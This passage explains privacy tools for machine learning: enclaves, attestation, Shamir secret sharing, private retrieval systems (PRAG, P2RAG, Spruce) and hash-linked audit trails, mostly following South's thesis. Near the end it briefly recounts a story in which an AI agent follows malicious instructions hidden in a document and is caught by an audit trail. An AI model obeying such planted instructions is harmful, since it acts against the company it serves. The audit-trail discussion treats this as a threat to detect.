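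The code can also change its behaviour after Ruth has checked it. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, points out that standard attestation measures a system when it starts, so it can't detect an attacker who later loads a different model or corrupts the weights in memory. The thesis proposes a monitor that watches the program as it runs and records evidence that the right part of the code produced the output. The thesis tests the monitor on a system that routes inputs between classifiers, which is much simpler than a large language model.

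Hardware changes may mean more checking is needed. Intel is phasing out SGX, one of the enclave types South names, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. SGX isolates part of a program, whereas TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. TDX therefore makes it easier to run existing software in an enclave, but there is more code that could contain a flaw exposing members' data.

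Members would depend on the chip's manufacturer even if the software were flawless. South and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a computation's timing or physical effects. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key this way could forge attestations, and Ruth's check would pass even if an ordinary computer were reading her review. South and colleagues suggest multi-party computation for communities unwilling to accept that risk, but it is slower and requires members to trust that the parties running it won't collude.

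## Private search across several servers, and how the tools combine

An enclave puts everyone's records in one place, and its users must trust the company that made the chip. *Don't forget private retrieval* (Zyskind, South and Pentland, 2023) proposed spreading the records over several servers run by different organisations, so that no single operator can read the records or the questions. The proposed system, Private Retrieval Augmented Generation (PRAG), uses multi-party computation only for the search. Omar's computer receives the matching documents and sends them, with his question, to a language model that he must trust separately, such as one in an enclave.

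### Splitting a number into shares

PRAG relies on secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose Ruth wants to store the number 7 on three servers. Her computer picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 7 + 3x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16. Her computer divides each value by 11 and keeps only the remainder, so the first server gets 10, the second gets 2 and the third gets 5.

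Any two servers can recover the secret by finding the line through their points. The slope between 10 and 2 is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the line's value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line gives the first server a 10, and all these lines are equally likely. PRAG uses a 32-bit or 64-bit prime instead of 11.

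The servers can also calculate with shares. If Omar's computer hides the number 2 as 2 + 5x, the servers receive 7, 1 and 6. Each server adds its two shares without exchanging messages with the others. The results, 6, 3 and 0, lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the two secrets.

Multiplication is harder. If each server multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a parabola, and recovering the product takes all three servers. The servers must exchange masked values to get back to a line before they can continue. To keep a secret from t colluding servers, the sharing uses a polynomial of degree t. A product then has degree 2t, and determining it takes 2t + 1 servers, which is why PRAG requires that fewer than half the servers collude. With two servers, fewer than half means none, so the guarantee is useful only with three or more.

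### Searching without seeing the question

Omar's computer turns his question into an embedding and sends each server a share of every number in it. The servers already hold shares of every document's embedding. To measure how similar two embeddings are, the servers multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. Each server can add up its own products first and mask only the total, so comparing two embeddings of 768 numbers takes one exchange between servers instead of 768.

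In an exact search, the servers compare the question with every document and find the best match through a knockout tournament, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 documents. They do all this on shares, so they never see the scores or the winner. To find the second-best match, they lower the winner's hidden score and run the tournament again. The search time therefore grows with the number of documents Omar wants.

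For larger databases, PRAG groups similar documents into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest ones:

1. The servers compare the question with the centre of each cluster.
2. They find the nearest clusters and record each choice as a list with a 1 for that cluster and a 0 for every other. Each server holds only shares of the list, so it can't tell where the 1 is.
3. They multiply these lists by the whole index. The zeros wipe out every other cluster, leaving shares of the embeddings in the chosen ones.
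4. They compare those embeddings with the question and rank them by tournament.
5. They use the same kind of list to fetch the best documents, and Omar's computer combines the shares into readable text.

Suppose a million documents are grouped into 1,000 clusters of 1,000. If the servers search 10 clusters, they compare the question with 1,000 cluster centres and 10,000 documents, for a total of 11,000 comparisons. An exact search would need a million.

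The third step must still process the entire database, because skipping a cluster would reveal that it was not chosen. The servers multiply all million embeddings by each of the 10 lists, which takes about 10 times as many multiplications as comparing the question with every document. PRAG reduces communication, the usual bottleneck in multi-party computation. Each server does these multiplications on its own, and the servers exchange values only for the 10,000 embeddings that remain. This communication grows roughly with the square root of the database's size, so a database 100 times larger would need about 10 times the communication but 100 times the calculation.

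Zyskind and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that tells the servers which clusters to open. The question and documents stay hidden, but the servers learn roughly what the question is about. Even though the cluster centres are hidden too, an operator who belonged to the community could ask about lung disease, note which clusters opened and recognise when Omar asked something similar. The researchers suggest adding noise to the question and searching more clusters so that the servers learn the topic less precisely, but they don't report testing how much privacy this would preserve.

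### What the tests measured

In tests by Zyskind and colleagues, exact search found the single best match 97.5% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the database grew to 500,000 entries. The errors came from rounding, which matters most when several documents have nearly equal scores. Finding the best one or five matches among 100,000 entries took up to 10 seconds. This excludes the delays of a real network, because the researchers ran each "server" as a separate process on one 2.2 GHz processor.

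Private clustered search returned, on average, over 99% of the results that an unprotected clustered search would return. Both kinds of search can miss a good document if it is in a cluster they don't search.

### Whom users of PRAG must trust

PRAG assumes that every server follows the protocol. A server that didn't could corrupt the results, and Omar could not detect it. If two of the three operators pooled their shares, they could reconstruct every record and question without leaving a trace.

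The system also needs a trusted dealer to supply the random numbers that mask values during the search. A dealer who kept copies and gave them to one operator could expose intermediate results, such as how closely a question matched each document. Other protocols can generate the numbers without a dealer, but Zyskind and colleagues did not include this step in their timings. They also assumed that the data owners had already shared their records and that the records were already clustered. Clustering records that nobody may read is difficult, and South points to existing methods but does not test them with PRAG.

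Unlike Community Transformers, PRAG has no step that removes identifying details. Omar receives the documents themselves, so a member who asked enough questions could copy much of the pool.

### Faster private search since 2023

*P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PRAG's repeated tournaments with repeated guesses at a similarity threshold. The user's computer picks a threshold, and the servers count the documents that score above it without seeing the threshold or the scores. The computer then raises or lowers the threshold until it has about the right number of documents. A request for more documents needs fewer guesses, so it takes slightly less time.

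| Documents | Results requested | PRAG | P2RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.40 s | 0.11 s |
| 131,072 | 16 | 2.84 s | 0.75 s |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 22.9 s | 6.89 s |
| 131,072 | 128 | 19.5 s | 0.59 s |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 144 s | 0.45 s |

PRAG's code can't spread one search over several processor cores, so Ming and colleagues ran 96 searches at once and divided the total time by 96. A single PRAG search would therefore take longer than the time in the table. The table also leaves out network delays. With one server in Singapore and the other in Hong Kong, P2RAG's messages added about seven seconds to a search of a million documents.

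P2RAG needs only two servers, but they must not collude, and it still needs a trusted dealer. It guards against dishonest users by limiting how many documents each search can return. The user learns the count after each guess, which reveals a little about the database.

In *Spruce*, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained a model to compress each embedding of 768 numbers into 128 bits, so that similar texts get similar codes. Two servers count how many bits differ between the question's code and each document's, which takes much less communication than multiplying embeddings. They then reveal a rough list of candidates, typically 400 to 2,000 documents, and the user's computer ranks these with the full embeddings. A search took 0.21 seconds for about 383,000 documents and 2.97 seconds for 5.4 million, roughly seven times faster than P2RAG on the same machine. Hua and Xiao did not test PRAG.

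This speed reduces privacy because the servers see which encrypted documents make the rough list. Over many searches, they could work out which documents resemble each other. In a stress test with 20,000 questions, 10% to 28% of an attacker's guesses about similar documents were right. An optional version hides which stored documents the list refers to. The user's computer chooses the clusters and fetches them privately, and the servers search about a fifth of the database. This cut the longest search to 1.09 seconds and kept 94% to 97% of the ranking quality of an ordinary search.

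Both newer systems have one data owner who can read all the documents while preparing the index, and Spruce also assumes its users can be trusted. This suits a company renting cloud servers better than a neighbourhood where people want to keep their records from each other. PRAG is meant for the second, harder case, but it assumes the index has already been built.

Other designs do not need independent servers. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with the same name, searched 100,000 entries on one server using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The search took about 1.3 or 7.9 seconds, depending on the mode, but missed about a quarter of the correct results.

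Search is much easier when only the question is secret. According to *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026), a system called Tiptoe searches 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds using 45 servers. Tiptoe does not hide the pages from the servers, so it could not protect Ruth's review.

### Choosing between enclaves and multi-party computation

South presents enclaves and multi-party computation as alternatives for the same job, but enclaves are much faster. Even P2RAG took 9 to 11 times as long as an unprotected search, not counting network delays, whereas confidential GPUs slow a language model by only a few per cent. Multi-party computation is also too slow for running large language models, so a community that used it for search would probably still need an enclave to generate answers.

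The two approaches also fail differently. A flaw in a chip's design could expose every community that uses the chip, while collusion between operators exposes only the communities they serve. Collusion is harder to detect, though. Omar can verify which code an enclave runs, but no technical check can show him that three companies have kept their shares apart, so he has to rely on contracts, competition between the companies or the law.

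A community can combine PRAG with secure enclaves by running each server inside an enclave from a different manufacturer. An attacker would then have to break more than one manufacturer's hardware. The messaging service Signal takes this approach in SecureValueRecovery2, according to Ming and colleagues. Remote attestation would also give Omar evidence that each server had loaded the right search code, which he would have to trust if he used PRAG alone.

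### From hospital records to a patient's question

Most systems need different tools at different stages. In one of South's examples, a developer first trains a medical model on public data and publishes zero-knowledge proofs about that data. The developer then trains it on patient records held by several hospitals, using federated learning and differential privacy.

Once the model is in use, general medical questions can go to an ordinary cloud service over an encrypted connection. Questions about a particular patient go to a model inside an enclave. The hospital keeps its own records in a local database. To look up new treatments in an outside database, the hospital uses private information retrieval, which hides what it is looking for from the database's owner.

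South writes that all of this is possible with existing technology, but does not build or test the combination. Each tool also leaves a question that the others don't answer:

| Stage | Tool | What it protects or proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on public data | Zero-knowledge proofs | The listed data meet a stated condition | Did the developer train on exactly those data? |
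| Training on patient records | Federated learning and differential privacy | Raw records stay in the hospitals, and the model reveals little about any patient | Did the developer add the promised noise? |
| Answering patients' questions | Secure enclave | The company running the model can't read the questions | Are the answers medically sound? |
| Looking up new treatments | Private information retrieval | The database's owner can't see what the hospital wants | Is the database accurate and complete? |

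### Whether the guarantees add up

South argues that layering these tools gives stronger guarantees than any one of them could. Together they cover more threats, but when every protection has to work, adding more also creates more points of failure. In a hypothetical case where a patient's privacy depends on five independent protections, each with a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

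Layers that protect the same data reduce the chance of a failure that exposes it. If PRAG ran in three enclaves from different manufacturers, and each had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least two failed would be about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single enclave holding all the data. South advises designers to minimise or distribute what users have to trust. This suggests adding a second layer of protection where a failure would do most harm, such as around the patient records, before adding tools elsewhere.

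Proofs from different stages also have to refer to the same thing. Suppose the hospital publishes an evaluation attestation that its model passed a diagnostic test. The attestation contains a hash of the model's weights, and the enclave reports a hash of its code. Unless the enclave also reports which weights it loaded, a patient can't tell whether the enclave is running the tested model. If the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, the enclave must run that version too for the hashes to match.

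South proposes linking the stages with small signed records. In the thesis's example of a company's AI agent, each component signs a record of what it did, and hashes connect the records into an audit trail that leaves out sensitive content. In a short story in the thesis, an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. The manager sees that the model's hash doesn't match the patched version's and discovers that the company was running an old model. Audit trails are well suited to catching this kind of mismatch.

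A chain of hashes is less useful for working out why a patient received bad advice. Hashes can show that nobody has changed a record, but an investigator must eventually read some of the contents to learn what happened. The chain also omits any event that no component recorded. PRAG makes investigation harder because it hides from its servers which documents they returned, so the only readable list may be on the user's computer. An auditor would need the user's cooperation, or a rule agreed in advance about who may open the records and when.

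The combined tools could give an auditor reliable evidence about particular computations. To audit the whole system, someone would still have to check the links between the stages, judge the model's medical advice and ask whether the hospital had chosen the right things to prove.

### Advice for regulators

South suggests that regulators could accept, or even require, cryptographic proof that a system meets a safety, fairness or data standard. Such proofs could support the compliance checks in the European Union's AI Act. They work best for rules a computer can check, such as a maximum difference in error rates between two groups of patients. For a rule that a hospital must manage risks "adequately", someone would first have to decide what counts as adequate.

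South also wants policymakers to encourage or require enclaves and multi-party computation where feasible, and to help the tools mature. He warns in his thesis that they are expensive to run and need specialists to set up correctly. A strict requirement could therefore favour large companies over the small communities he hopes will use the tools, unless governments or others pay for shared software and independent reviews of its code.
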